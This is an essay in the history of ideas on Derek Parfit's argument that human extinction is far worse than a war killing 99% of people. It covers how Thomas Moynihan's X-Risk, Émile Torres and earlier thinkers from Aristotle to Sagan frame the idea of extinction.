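# Derek Parfit in Thomas Moynihan's X-Risk and other histories of human extinction

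## Parfit's argument about extinction and Moynihan's book

In the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that human extinction would be far worse than a war that killed nearly everyone. Philosophers still debate his version of the case for preventing extinction. In *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020), the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan asks when people first became able to think of the human species disappearing forever while the physical universe goes on without it. He answers that the sciences and philosophy of the Enlightenment made this possible. In shorter writings on the same history, he places Parfit near its end.

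### Three outcomes

*Reasons and Persons* deals with rationality, personal identity and what people owe to future generations. The argument about extinction takes up about a page of the book's last section, "How Both Human History, and the History of Ethics, May Be Just Beginning". Parfit asks the reader to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's existing population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%.

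Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone would dispute that peace is best and the war that kills everyone is worst. Parfit believes that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war. Most people, he writes, think the opposite. They would be right if only deaths counted, since the 99% war kills ninety-nine of every hundred people alive and total war kills one more.

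Parfit's reason is that the Earth will remain inhabitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If humanity survives, everything so far may be a tiny fraction of civilized history. He likens the whole of that history to a single day, in which the past would take up less than one second. If we take 5,000 years for his "few thousand" and a billion years for the whole, the past is five millionths of the total, or about 0.4 of the 86,400 seconds in a day. The past would still fill less than a second if civilization began at any time in the last 11,500 years.

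Parfit uses no symbols, but a few make the assumptions behind his comparison explicit. Let P be the value of the lives of people now alive, F the value of everything that follows them if there is peace, and R the value of everything that follows if only 1% survive. The loss from the 99% war is then 0.99P + (F − R), and the further loss from killing the last 1% is 0.01P + R. If the future is as large as Parfit thinks, P hardly matters to either sum, and the second loss is greater whenever R is more than half of F. It is *very much* greater only if R is close to F, which requires the survivors to rebuild and their descendants to do about as well as the descendants of a world at peace.

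Parfit does not argue for that in the passage, and it is a weak point that critics can attack without disputing his ethics. Alexandrie and Eden do so in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective*. They grant that welfare should be added up across all people and times alike, but they question the demography, including the assumption that humanity recovers from any catastrophe short of extinction, leaving population levels unchanged in the long run.

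If the survivors never recovered, a war that killed 99% of people would also deprive humanity of most of its future. This case is covered by the term "existential risk" in the sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. As *Extinction of the human species* points out, this includes irrecoverable collapse in which some people survive. Parfit's comparison is narrower, because he compares extinction with a disaster from which he seems to expect humanity to recover.

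### The appeal to happiness and the appeal to achievement

Losing a billion years of future history matters only if those years would contain something of value. Parfit says that two very different groups would share his view and gives each group's reason, but he doesn't say which group he belongs to.

Classical utilitarians would appeal to happiness. They think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, a view now called total utilitarianism, so they count every happy life that extinction prevents as a loss. A billion years could hold an enormous number of such lives. Parfit takes from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick the verdict that wiping out humanity would be "by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes". The reasoning also assumes that future lives would contain more happiness than suffering. Much later, in *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit considered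 the same question about the past and was "inclined to believe" that, so far as he knew it, the past had held more happiness than suffering.

Parfit could hardly let his argument about extinction depend on total utilitarianism, given the rest of *Reasons and Persons*. The New York Review of Books credits the book with launching population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. In Part Four, which is about this field, Parfit shows that classical utilitarianism leads to what he calls the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population whose members all live very well, some vastly larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would contain more total happiness and would therefore be better. Parfit wanted a theory that avoids this result. He called it Theory X and admitted that he had not found it.

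The other group Parfit describes sees little value in the mere sum of happiness. They care about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a wholly just world-wide community. For them, extinction would be extremely bad because it would prevent the highest achievements of these kinds, which would come in future centuries.

This appeal to achievement does not need total utilitarianism, because the value lies in the quality of the best work, not in the number of people who enjoy their lives. Even if extra happy lives added nothing to the goodness of the world, and the future population were small, extinction would still prevent the scientific discoveries and just institutions that those people might have produced. Someone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion absurd can therefore agree with Parfit about the two wars. But this argument assumes that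 the best is still to come. The billion years also matter less here, because the arts might reach their peak after a few thousand years and stay there, whereas a sum of happiness can grow with every century.

Parfit's own example of unfinished work is ethics. He argues that belief in God or in many gods prevented the free development of moral reasoning, and many people have studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960. He calls non-religious ethics the youngest and least advanced of the sciences, and so the one that could progress most. A reader who doubts that ethics makes progress can set this example aside and use physics and music instead.

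Both appeals conflict with a common view of morality, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Since people who never exist suffer no harm, this view implies that the 99% war accounts for nearly all of the damage and that Parfit ranks the gaps the wrong way round. He had argued against the view earlier in Part Four, using the Non-Identity Problem. A policy of depleting natural resources changes which people are later born. Those who grow up in the poorer world would not have existed under a policy of conservation, so if their lives are worth living, the depletion was worse for no one. Parfit thinks there must still be an objection to the policy, and that it has to concern the quality and quantity of the lives people live, whoever those people turn out to be. Whether a reader accepts his ranking depends largely on whether this argument succeeds.

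The wording of the passage depends on the printing. The first printing has "as we now could, this outcome would be much worse than most people think"; later printings change "could" to "can" and "would be" to "will be".

### The restatement in *On What Matters*

Parfit returned to the subject of human survival late in his life. In the 2011 volumes of *On What Matters*, he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", a dangerous and decisive period after which humanity's descendants could spread through the galaxy. In the third volume, published in 2017 just after his death, he discussed how much rich people owe to the poorest, then wrote that nothing now matters more than how people deal with the "various risks to the survival of humanity".

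Parfit no longer mentions the two wars or the sum. He now considers a range of risks, some of them created by humans, and a future that extends beyond the Earth. If humanity gets through the next few centuries, he writes, its "descendants or successors" could end these risks by settling the galaxy, and they might achieve great goods that no one can now imagine. This is closer to the appeal to achievement than to the appeal to happiness. He also argues, as he did not in the 1984 passage, that if humans are the only rational beings in the universe, as he thought some recent evidence suggested, it matters even more that they have successors.

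### Moynihan and *X-Risk*

Moynihan came to the subject from studying English literature. In an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea, *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, he recalled encountering a style of criticism that used history to undermine present-day beliefs. He wanted to show that thought had clearly made progress in some areas, and extinction gave him an example. He said there were hundreds of books on the history of apocalypse, but he could not find one on the history of human extinction. His doctoral thesis at Oriel College, Oxford, *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (2019), was a first version of that history.

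He then worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, and planned another history, this time of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a central moral priority. Later he became a visiting research fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's *Thomas Moynihan* lists him as a research affiliate. He has therefore written the history of a field he works in, and he does not claim to be neutral about its value.

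Moynihan rejects the idea that existential risk is a secular version of religious prophecy. Unlike extinction, an apocalypse (the end of the world in religion or myth) completes a moral order, and value survives it in gods, souls or a rebirth. He holds that people could not conceive of extinction until the Enlightenment and that today's research on existential risk continues a project more than two centuries old. His largest claim is that learning to think about extinction, and so to take responsibility for preventing it, is a defining part of being modern.

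This is a claim about what people were able to think, which is much stronger than saying that they seldom thought about it. It also depends on the definition, under which an ancient author who wrote that mankind would perish, but expected it to return in another age, is not a counterexample.

The book has six chapters. The first begins with the physicist Enrico Fermi's puzzle about why such a large and old universe shows no sign of other civilizations, and then distinguishes extinction from apocalypse. The second, on astrobiology, follows the decline of the belief that other worlds are full of humanlike beings. That belief drew on the principle of plenitude, the old assumption that every real possibility is realised sooner or later. The third covers geology and fossils, which showed that species had died out and that the Earth had not always been hospitable.

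The fourth chapter deals with forecasting. Demographers began to count humanity as a single population, and probability theory gave people a way to reason about disasters that had never happened. The fifth covers omnicide, humanity's destruction of itself, and thinkers who saw extinction as the natural outcome of technology or doubted that humanity was worth preserving. In the last chapter, Moynihan draws on Immanuel Kant to explain why people should care about extinction. If values are rules that rational beings give themselves, they last only as long as those beings do, so rational beings have a reason to keep their kind in existence.

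### Where Moynihan writes about Parfit

Moynihan has told this history several times, and the versions differ in content. Besides the thesis and the book, he wrote an article for the journal *Futures*, *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020), which traces the idea through geoscience, demography and probability. He also briefly stated the thesis on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*. He adapted the timeline *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020) from the book for the MIT Press Reader, and wrote a long illustrated essay for the magazine *TANK*.

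In the book's opening chapter, Moynihan names population ethics, the field Parfit founded, as one of three developments that brought rigour to the subject of human extinction, which people had left to speculation and science fiction. The others are the doomsday argument, which uses probability to estimate how many humans are still to be born, and the anthropic principle, according to which observers can find themselves only in a universe that permits observers.

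Moynihan's remarks on *Reasons and Persons* come from the shorter pieces. In the timeline he gives the book a two-sentence entry under 1984, saying that population ethics "clarifies the unique moral severity of total human extinction". In the *TANK* essay he introduces Parfit's passage as "perhaps the clearest statement" of a thought that others had voiced since the 1950s, sets out the three outcomes and quotes the comparison with a day. His quotation omits the sentence in which Parfit concludes that the difference between the two wars may be the difference between a tiny fraction of history and all the rest.

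The essay also emphasizes one side of Parfit's argument. When Moynihan explains why the lost future matters, he writes about growth in the arts and sciences, the youth of non-religious ethics, and forms of justice that no one can yet conceive. He leaves the classical utilitarians, whom Parfit put first, out of this part of the essay, and mentions Sidgwick only later, among Parfit's predecessors.

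## How Moynihan's history leads from the Enlightenment to Parfit

Parfit's argument assumes that humanity can end while the Earth goes on, and that once humanity has ended it will not return. It also assumes that the people of the world form a single population, of which a war could kill 99% or 100%, and that it matters morally if people who would have lived later never exist. Moynihan tries to explain how Western thinkers came to believe each of these things. By his account, almost none of these thinkers accepted the first two assumptions before 1600.

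Moynihan's timeline sorts the story into four phases. Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a rival history, dates the main changes differently.

| Phase | Dates | What people assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Indestructible value | Prehistory to 1600 | Goodness belongs to the structure of the universe, and whatever perishes will return |
| Cosmic nonchalance | 1600 to 1800 | Planets can perish, but others have humanlike inhabitants, so nothing disappears for good |
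| Cosmic loneliness | 1800 to 1950 | Much of the universe may be lifeless, and human extinction is possible but remote |
| Astronomical value | About 1950 to the present | Extinction is a pressing danger, and a vast amount of value depends on avoiding it |

*Reasons and Persons* belongs to the last phase. Moynihan described this phase to the newsletter Anti-Apocalyptus as a growing sense that humans, in a part of the cosmos that looks empty, could change the amount of value in the universe by surviving and expanding outwards. Parfit's 1984 passage only partly fits this description, because he measures humanity's long future there by how long the Earth will stay habitable. Elsewhere in the book he imagines people from the Earth living in other solar systems, but only as an example in population ethics. He argued much later that spreading through the galaxy could end the risks to humanity's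 survival.

### Extinction and apocalypse

Moynihan calls extinction and apocalypse "false friends", a term for words in two languages that look alike but differ in meaning, such as the English "gift" and the German *Gift* ("poison"). On the Christian day of judgement, God separates the good souls from the bad, and justice prevails whatever people have done in the meantime. Augustine compared the world to an oil press that sorts souls under the pressure of famine and war. Extinction has no such purpose. The species dies, perhaps by accident, and the rest of nature carries on. Moynihan finds the first proper depiction of human extinction in Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which a pandemic kills humanity while other ecosystems survive.

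He also thinks the two ideas encourage different behaviour. People who expect a final judgement have no reason to try to prevent it and cannot correct a prophecy that comes from God, whereas people who see extinction as a natural event can estimate how likely it is, find mistakes in the estimate and take precautions.

Parfit's comparison depends on this distinction. If souls outlive their bodies, a war that kills the last 1% of people ends history on Earth, but much of what believers care about survives. Parfit assumes that nothing like a soul would survive.

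Moynihan has slightly softened his contrast between religious ideas of apocalypse and existential risk. When Anti-Apocalyptus asked him how the two relate, he began, "To be blunt, none." In a later podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, he said that some traditions outside Christianity share some features of the modern idea, though he thinks none has all of them. His claim of a sharp break is therefore easier to defend for Christian Europe than for the whole world.

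### How lost things stopped coming back

Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that giving up belief in God was not enough to make extinction thinkable, because ancient materialists missed the idea too. He blames the principle of plenitude, which he states in three versions. The weakest is that whatever can happen will happen. A stronger one adds that it will happen reliably and repeatedly, and the strongest is that everything possible is happening now. Only the two stronger ones rule out permanent extinction. The weakest would hold even if people disappeared tomorrow and never came back, because humanity has already existed.

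Aristotle held a version of this view in which things recur. "Anything then which always exists is absolutely imperishable," he wrote in *On the Heavens*. As Moynihan reconstructs the reasoning, a species that could vanish for good would have done so already, so the species still here cannot. Similarly, Aristotle thought people had probably developed each art and science as far as possible, and lost it again, "infinitely often". This is the basis of what Moynihan calls the indestructibility of value. If every good thing returns in time, people can change the amount of good around them but never the total.

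Moynihan counts the Roman poet Lucretius as a believer in plenitude, although some of his lines sound modern on their own. In a largely materialist poem of about 50 BC, Lucretius wrote that the world was ageing and would fall apart, and he spoke of humankind perishing. Moynihan classes him as a believer because he also wrote that nature renews one thing from another, that there can be "no final instance of a dying kind", and that other parts of the universe have peoples of their own.

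The belief persisted after astronomers began using telescopes. Galileo and others saw spots on the Sun, which suggested that suns decay and that their planetary systems might die with them. The French writer Bernard de Fontenelle replied in 1686 that new stars replace the old ones, and concluded that no species could truly become extinct. Fontenelle supports Moynihan's argument better than Aristotle does, because he accepted that worlds end and still denied that anything was lost.

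Some of the ideas that undermined plenitude are older than the Enlightenment. Around 1100 the Persian theologian Al-Ghazâlî began to treat a thing as possible if it was logically coherent, whether or not it had ever happened. By about 1300 theologians such as William of Ockham were imagining a world without human minds, though they believed God would never create one. Moynihan includes both in his timeline, so it is odd that he also writes there that the idea of human extinction "did not, and could not, exist until a few centuries ago". He could reply that God would still be present in Ockham's empty world, so value would remain. Even so, medieval logicians had already developed part of the idea before the Enlightenment gave people reasons to take it seriously.

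Fossils were one such reason. Medieval scholars had explained them as "jokes of nature", stones that imitated animals. According to Hear This Idea, even after naturalists accepted that fossils were the remains of living things, John Ray supposed that the unfamiliar species still lived in unexplored regions. Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley proposed in the 1680s that some species had died out in geological upheavals, but few people agreed. By 1800 the French naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species.

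A follower of Fontenelle could still say that the lost animals lived on another planet. In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach rejected that argument for humans, because he thought humanity might be specific to the Earth, in which case the planet's destruction would end the species irreversibly. Rudolf Clausius's theory of entropy, named in 1865, then undermined the belief in endless cycles. Energy is conserved, but the amount that can do work declines. If everything valuable needs usable energy, the universe can produce only a finite amount of value, and wasting it reduces the total.

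D'Holbach and Shelley wrote about extinction before the concept of entropy existed, so the idea of extinction cannot have depended on it. Entropy also did not end the hope that another intelligent species would replace humanity. Moynihan names the astronomer Edwin Hubble among those who still expected intelligence to evolve again, and says that doubts took hold only with the biologist George Gaylord Simpson's 1964 paper "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids". Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* twenty years later, and in its passage on extinction he does not consider whether another species might replace humanity.

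### Humanity as one population

Asking what share of humanity a war would kill requires thinking of humanity as a countable whole, an idea Moynihan dates to the population science of the early eighteenth century. In 1721 Montesquieu wrote about humanity dying out through infertility, and in 1758 Carl Linnaeus classified humans among the animals as the genus *Homo*.

Probability theory developed over the same period. Gerolamo Cardano had analysed dice in 1564 by considering all the ways they could fall. Thomas Bayes's work, published in 1763, gave rules for reasoning about the probability of an event before any trials, which matters for a disaster that no one could have observed and recorded. Ten years later the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated how likely a comet was to hit the Earth.

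Pierre-Simon Laplace added in 1796 that a low chance of collision accumulates over long periods. If the yearly chance is *p*, and each year is independent, the chance of at least one collision in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one in a million a year, this comes to about 63% over a million years. Yet Laplace did not share the modern view of what was at stake, because he was confident that civilization would rise again after a collision.

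Parfit's percentages rely on the idea of a single world population. His argument does not rely on probability, because he asks only how bad extinction would be. People need probability to decide how much effort to put into preventing it.

### Kant and Sidgwick

Comets and fossils could show that humanity might disappear, but whether that would matter was a question for moral philosophy. Moynihan reads Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) as a warning against letting moral preferences distort theories about the world. The idea that the amount of good in the universe is constant is not true just because people like it. As Hear This Idea points out, Kant was still ready, in the same book, to bet all his earthly goods that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants. But by offering a bet he admitted that he could be wrong, which Fontenelle had not done.

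In Moynihan's account, Kant held that life has only "the value which we ourselves give" it. Kant thought that a world without humans would be "a mere waste" and would serve no ultimate end. He feared that some catastrophe might push the human species aside before it had made moral progress. He also thought that keeping humanity going as it was would not be enough, because people had a duty to develop its capacity for greater perfection. Moynihan assembles this position from several of Kant's writings.

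Utilitarians reached a similar conclusion by adding up happiness. Sidgwick held that when a person lives cannot affect how much their happiness counts. Present actions can change how many people live later, so the size of the future population is itself a moral question. In the final edition of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) also favoured counting the happiness of every being that can feel pleasure or pain, as Bentham and Mill had.

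Moynihan reports that Sidgwick called allowing human extinction "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view" as early as 1874. Sidgwick was discussing celibacy and what would follow if everyone refused to have children. He added that the verdict assumes human happiness is superior to that of other animals. Unlike in Parfit's wars, nobody in this case dies early, so nearly all the loss lies in the people who never exist.

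### From Jeans's postage stamps to Schell and Sagan

Sidgwick gave no estimate of how long the future might be. In 1929 the physicist James Jeans estimated that the Earth would probably remain habitable for about a million million years. He asked his readers to imagine a postage stamp on a penny, on top of an obelisk about 20 metres high. The thickness of the stamp represents recorded history, the stamp and penny together represent the age of the human species, and the whole height represents the age of the Earth. He then asked them to add another stamp for the next 5,000 years of civilization, and to keep adding stamps until the pile is as high as Mont Blanc.

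Jeans's image is much like Parfit's comparison of history with a day. Both men set a few thousand years of civilization against a far longer future, and both expected the greatest achievements to lie ahead. Jeans's future was a thousand times longer than Parfit's billion years. If that future were a day, recorded history would last less than half a thousandth of a second. Jeans also knew that an accident, such as a collision in space, might cut this future short, and he thought such a long future gave the living a responsibility.

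But he took comfort from the numbers, and wrote that even a shortened pile would leave tens of thousands of millions of years. He did not ask how much worse losing everyone would be than losing nearly everyone. The accidents Moynihan quotes from him are astronomical ones that nobody could be blamed for.

Nuclear weapons changed that. In 1958 Bertrand Russell argued that it would be better to let a totalitarian power conquer the world than to fight a war that annihilated humanity, because despotisms and dark ages had ended before, but extinction would be irreversible. The philosopher Sidney Hook objected to the idea of a duty to the unborn, which sounded to him as if millions of souls were waiting for their turn. He said he did not "share this theology", and added that if there were such souls, perhaps they could find bodies elsewhere.

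Moynihan answers that Hook is the one close to theology, because he hopes that value will reappear on some other world. This takes Hook's sarcastic remark too literally. His serious point was that people who never exist cannot be owed anything. Parfit's work on the Non-Identity Problem offers a better reply, because it allows an outcome to be worse even if it is worse for nobody, and so doesn't require souls waiting to be born.

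In 1973 the Estonian astronomer Ernst Öpik condemned "compromise", by which he meant securing peace for one's own generation by sacrificing thousands of later ones that would never live. A year later the economist Robert Heilbroner placed his hope in people's ability to form "a collective bond of identity with future generations". He was writing about what might motivate people to act, and his remark implies no ranking of disasters.

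The writer and anti-nuclear campaigner Jonathan Schell came closer to Parfit in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He divided extinction into two deaths, the death of everyone now alive and the loss of all future generations. He thought the second was far worse, and that people overlook it because the first already overwhelms them. The New York Review of Books also quotes his description of human self-destruction as "a death in the cradle". Like Parfit's comparison with a day, the phrase implies that history has hardly started.

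The astronomer Carl Sagan put a number on the second death in a 1983 article on nuclear war and climate. He wrote that any numerical measure of extinction should include the people who would never be born. He assumed a constant population of about five billion, lifespans of about a hundred years and another ten million years for humanity, which he took as typical of a successful species. That makes 100,000 successive populations, or some 500 trillion people. By this measure, he concluded, extinction was a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions.

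By 1984, other writers had already pointed out the long future, the irreversible loss and the unborn generations. Parfit added a cleaner comparison, between two wars that kill almost the same number of living people. If one is much worse than the other, the extra deaths can hardly be the reason. He also had an argument for readers who, unlike Sagan, see little value in the mere number of happy lives.

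### Aristotle and Parfit on progress

Moynihan contrasts Parfit with Aristotle on whether the best work is already done. Aristotle wrote that over the ages "almost everything has been found out", so an inquirer mostly recovers what earlier people knew. Parfit mentions a similar modern view, that ethics cannot progress because everything has already been said, and replies that non-religious ethics has barely begun.

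The historian Arnold Toynbee had made this reversal before Parfit. In 1935 he used Jeans's figures to argue, against Plato and Aristotle, that most achievement lay ahead, and he calculated that there was time for another 1,743 million civilizations.

The contrast affects only one of Parfit's two appeals. If Aristotle were right, extinction would destroy no undiscovered truths, and the argument from future achievement would lose most of its force. The classical utilitarian's argument would keep its force, since people can enjoy their lives without discovering anything. Parfit does not name Aristotle as his opponent, and he allows that a few ancient Greeks and Romans may have devoted their lives to non-religious ethics.

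### What Parfit took from his predecessors

Moynihan says these writers expressed similar thoughts, but does not claim that Parfit learned from each of them. Parfit certainly drew on Sidgwick, whom he names in the passage as the source of the "greatest crime" verdict and the phrase "ideal goods". He changes the verdict slightly, applying it to "the destruction of mankind" instead of a universal refusal to have children.

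There is little evidence for the others. The index of names in Parfit's first printing has no entry for Jeans, Hook, Öpik, Heilbroner or Sagan. The only work by Russell in the bibliography is an essay on the theory of knowledge. Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* is in the bibliography, but the index lists no other page for him. That is not conclusive, because the index omits Sidgwick's appearances in the passage about extinction. Parfit evidently knew of Schell's book, but nothing in the passage shows that he took his argument from it.

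Parfit acknowledges other influences in his notes that Moynihan leaves out of the essay. He credits much of the recent debate on population to a 1967 article by the philosopher Jan Narveson, "Utilitarianism and New Generations". He also says he is much indebted throughout Part Four to unpublished work by Jeff McMahan, and his bibliography lists a forthcoming essay by McMahan, "Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations". Parfit's documented predecessors are thus mostly academic philosophers. His resemblance to Jeans and Sagan may only mean that people who compare a short past with a long future tend to reach similar conclusions.

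### Kant's place in the book

*X-Risk* itself builds towards Kant. Its last chapter is titled "Physical Salvation: Vocation", and Moynihan's publisher presents the effort to reduce existential risk as part of "the very vocation of the human". Moynihan told Anti-Apocalyptus that protecting ethical agents is "the imperative behind all imperatives", since nobody can carry out any other duty if nobody is left. He finds the usual argument from the scale of future consequences "utterly convincing", but offers his history as a further reason to care.

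This Kantian reason supports Parfit's ranking of the wars because a war that kills 99% of people leaves some rational beings who can recognise duties, while one that kills everyone leaves none. This is true however long the future would have lasted and whether or not the survivors rebuild their cities, so the argument does not depend on Parfit's assumption about recovery. But it does not explain why a large and flourishing civilization would be better than a small band of survivors, so Moynihan has to add Kant's duty of improvement.

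The Kantian view also leaves a gap. If all value comes from beings who value things, a universe without them contains no value, but also nobody whose standards it fails to meet. The Kantian has to say that people alive now have reason to prevent such a universe, judging it by their current standards. Parfit compares the outcomes directly. He holds that an outcome can be bad even if nobody has done wrong, as when an earthquake kills thousands, and he judges the loss of the future in the same way.

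If there were rational beings on other planets, this would also affect the two grounds differently. The Kantian reason would be weaker, because someone would still be left to recognise duties after human extinction, but for Parfit's classical utilitarians the loss of human happiness would be just as large.

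## How other histories of extinction thought place Parfit

Moynihan tells a single story in which people learn that humanity can die out and come to think that this would matter. Torres (2024), in *Human Extinction*, treats these as two separate histories. The first half of the book, "Existential Moods", covers what people in the West believed about whether and how humanity could end. The second half, "Existential Ethics", returns to early writers and traces what philosophers thought would be bad, or good, about extinction.

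Parfit belongs to the second history. He takes for granted that a war could kill everyone, so he contributes nothing to the first. Torres's graph of the dispute that Parfit made famous is on page 324. *La dictadura del futuro* (Mantella 2026), a Spanish article built on Torres's book, cites nearby pages for the philosopher Ernest Partridge (311) and the political scientist Joseph Nye (328), which suggests that the graph is in the ninth chapter, "Ethical Innovations of the Postwar Era". If so, Torres discusses Parfit before the chapter called "Astronomical Value and the Harm of Existence", whereas Moynihan places him in a phase named after astronomical value.

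Torres credits Parfit with spreading an idea that others had first. In a later paper, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) writes that Parfit "famously popularized" the thought that the last percentage point is different from the others. Sidgwick was "likely the first" to see that extinction could be terrible even if nothing about how it happened was bad. Sagan was probably the first to calculate how many future people were at stake. As far as Torres knows, Mary Shelley was the first to mourn, in *The Last Man*, the loss of what Parfit calls ideal goods.

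The claim about Shelley needs qualifying, because her narrator lists the knowledge, poetry and music that humanity already had, while Parfit is mainly concerned with achievements still to come.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as other philosophers distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad, at least to the extent that it made people suffer or die early against their will. Torres sorts philosophers by what they claim beyond this.

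| View | What happens to the badness when the last person dies in a catastrophe | If everyone freely stopped having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | It levels off | Nothing bad has happened |
| Further-loss | It jumps | Something very bad may have happened |
| Pro-extinctionist | It falls | The result is better than humanity continuing |

Most pro-extinctionists still object to killing anyone. The South African philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children.

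Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, uses Parfit's three outcomes to distinguish the equivalence view from the further-loss view. Both views hold that a nuclear war is worse the more people it kills. For Parfit, the badness "suddenly skyrockets" when the last person dies, because the whole future is also lost, while for an equivalence theorist it stops rising, because nobody is left to be harmed.

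As before, P is the value of the lives of people now alive, and R is the value of everything that follows if 1% survive. For Parfit, the loss from killing the last 1% is 0.01P + R. An equivalence theorist leaves out the value of the future, so that loss is only 0.01P, and the step from peace to the 99% war, with a loss of 0.99P, is ninety-nine times as bad.

In the paper on superintelligence, Torres draws the jump as a vertical arrow and says that for Parfit it might extend "thousands of feet or even miles" above the graph. Parfit gives no figure himself, but Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people, 62,500 times the roughly eight billion alive today, makes that length plausible. If preventing a life counts as much as ending one, and the line for the deaths rises five centimetres up the page, the arrow is about three kilometres long.

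Universal childlessness, Sidgwick's case, isolates the disagreement better than Parfit's wars do, because nobody dies early. In Torres's version, an artificial superintelligence persuades everyone that having children is wrong. An equivalence theorist has no objection if the persuasion is honest, while a further-loss theorist may still think the result a colossal tragedy. The advantage of Parfit's wars is that they show how someone horrified by mass death may still overlook the largest loss.

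Torres counts Jan Narveson, who thinks people have no duty to keep the species going, among the equivalence theorists. This puts Parfit on the opposite side from a philosopher whose work on population he had acknowledged. Torres is also an equivalence theorist, "with some qualifications", and wants to prevent catastrophes because of what they would do to the people alive at the time.

Torres adds that people who knew humanity was ending would suffer in ways that the victims of other disasters do not. Mantella doubts that most people would. He expects that they would still go to work and pay their taxes if the Sun were going to go out in 200 years. Even if Torres is right, this extra suffering is felt by people who are alive, so it cannot make the last step nearly as bad as Parfit thinks it is.

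### A historian with a position

Torres, like Moynihan, takes sides in the debate. According to the publisher's description, Torres argues that extinction would be very bad in most circumstances, but that the outcome might be good on balance. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, endorsed Torres's book as a "survey and critique" of modern thinking about extinction.

Mantella reports that Torres thinks it would be a pity if humanity died out before science had produced a complete picture of reality. This is close to Parfit's appeal to achievement, but Torres treats it as a preference and not a moral reason. Both Torres and Mantella reject the appeal to happiness because they hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Mantella says the further-loss argument is easy to dismiss from this position. That may be so, but Parfit offered the Non-Identity Problem as a reason not to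 take the position, and Mantella, who argues the point briefly, does not answer him.

In the article on health care, Torres also writes that health professionals who accept Parfit's view should give up work unrelated to extinction if the resources could do more to protect humanity's long-term survival. Torres then cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who agrees with Parfit and argues that, other things being equal, saving lives in rich countries matters more than saving lives in poor ones.

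Parfit's passage ranks three outcomes and implies neither conclusion. To derive a health budget from that ranking, one also needs to know how likely extinction is, how much a given sum would reduce the risk, and whether people must always do what produces the most value.

### Christianity or plenitude

Torres and Moynihan also disagree about what kept people from believing in extinction and when this changed. *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026), a newsletter essay from September 2026, is the most recent statement of Torres's side. It defines an existential mood as a public mood that comes from shared answers to questions such as whether extinction is possible, how likely it is and whether it could happen soon.

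Torres writes that for most of Western history, virtually everyone thought humanity was indestructible. The ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes expected all humans to disappear, but also expected them to return as the cosmic cycle went on. Torres calls a disappearance that may not be permanent "demographic extinction", and one that is permanent "terminal extinction".

After Christianity spread in the fourth and fifth centuries, even demographic extinction became more or less unthinkable, because Christians believed that humans had immortal souls and that their disappearance was not part of God's plan. On this account, people began to accept that humanity might be destructible only when Christianity retreated in the nineteenth century. Lord Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816) imagined a world without people. In the early 1850s physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics, which implied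 that the Earth would one day become uninhabitable, and a sense of distant but certain doom spread among educated people.

Moynihan blames plenitude instead, and Xenophanes fits that explanation better. Xenophanes lived some nine centuries before Christianity became the official religion of Rome, so something else must have led him to expect humanity's return. But Torres's article on health care names a second obstacle, the doctrine of the "Great Chain of Being", which held that God's creation is complete and can never lose a link. Torres says it was influential from the early first millennium until Cuvier and others demolished it. A creation that cannot lose a species is close to what Moynihan means by plenitude, so the two historians' accounts of the Christian centuries differ mostly in emphasis.

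D'Holbach was an atheist, which supports Torres's view that religion was an obstacle to belief in human extinction. But he described irreversible human extinction in the 1770s, which supports Moynihan's date. Torres writes in the health care article that "almost no one" believed in extinction before the nineteenth century, which allows for exceptions like d'Holbach. The 2026 essay makes the stronger claim that people began to accept it in that century for the first time in Western history, which d'Holbach contradicts.

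Moynihan and Torres disagree partly because they are dating different things. Moynihan looks for the first people who could conceive of human extinction, and Torres for the time when the idea became common. In Moynihan's own timeline, most people before 1800 assumed that nothing is lost for good. On either dating, extinction had been thinkable for well over a century when Parfit wrote, so the dispute hardly affects his place in the history.

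It matters more for Kant, whose later writings support the last chapter of *X-Risk*. Mantella reports that Torres quotes Kant's 1755 book on cosmology, in which Kant says that people should not regret the end of a world, because humans are as mortal as everything else. Mantella adds that Kant still thought human existence valuable. The book shows that Kant could regard extinction as possible long before he gave a reason to prevent it.

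### A research field that begins in 2002

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) is a history of the field of existential risk studies up to 2020. Beard and Torres refer readers to Moynihan's *Futures* article for why the idea of human extinction is so recent, and thank him for his comments. The reasons include religion, the belief that species could not die out, and the belief that humans stood apart from nature, which Darwin undermined. Also, until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists had little agreement that anything apart from the second law of thermodynamics could kill everyone.

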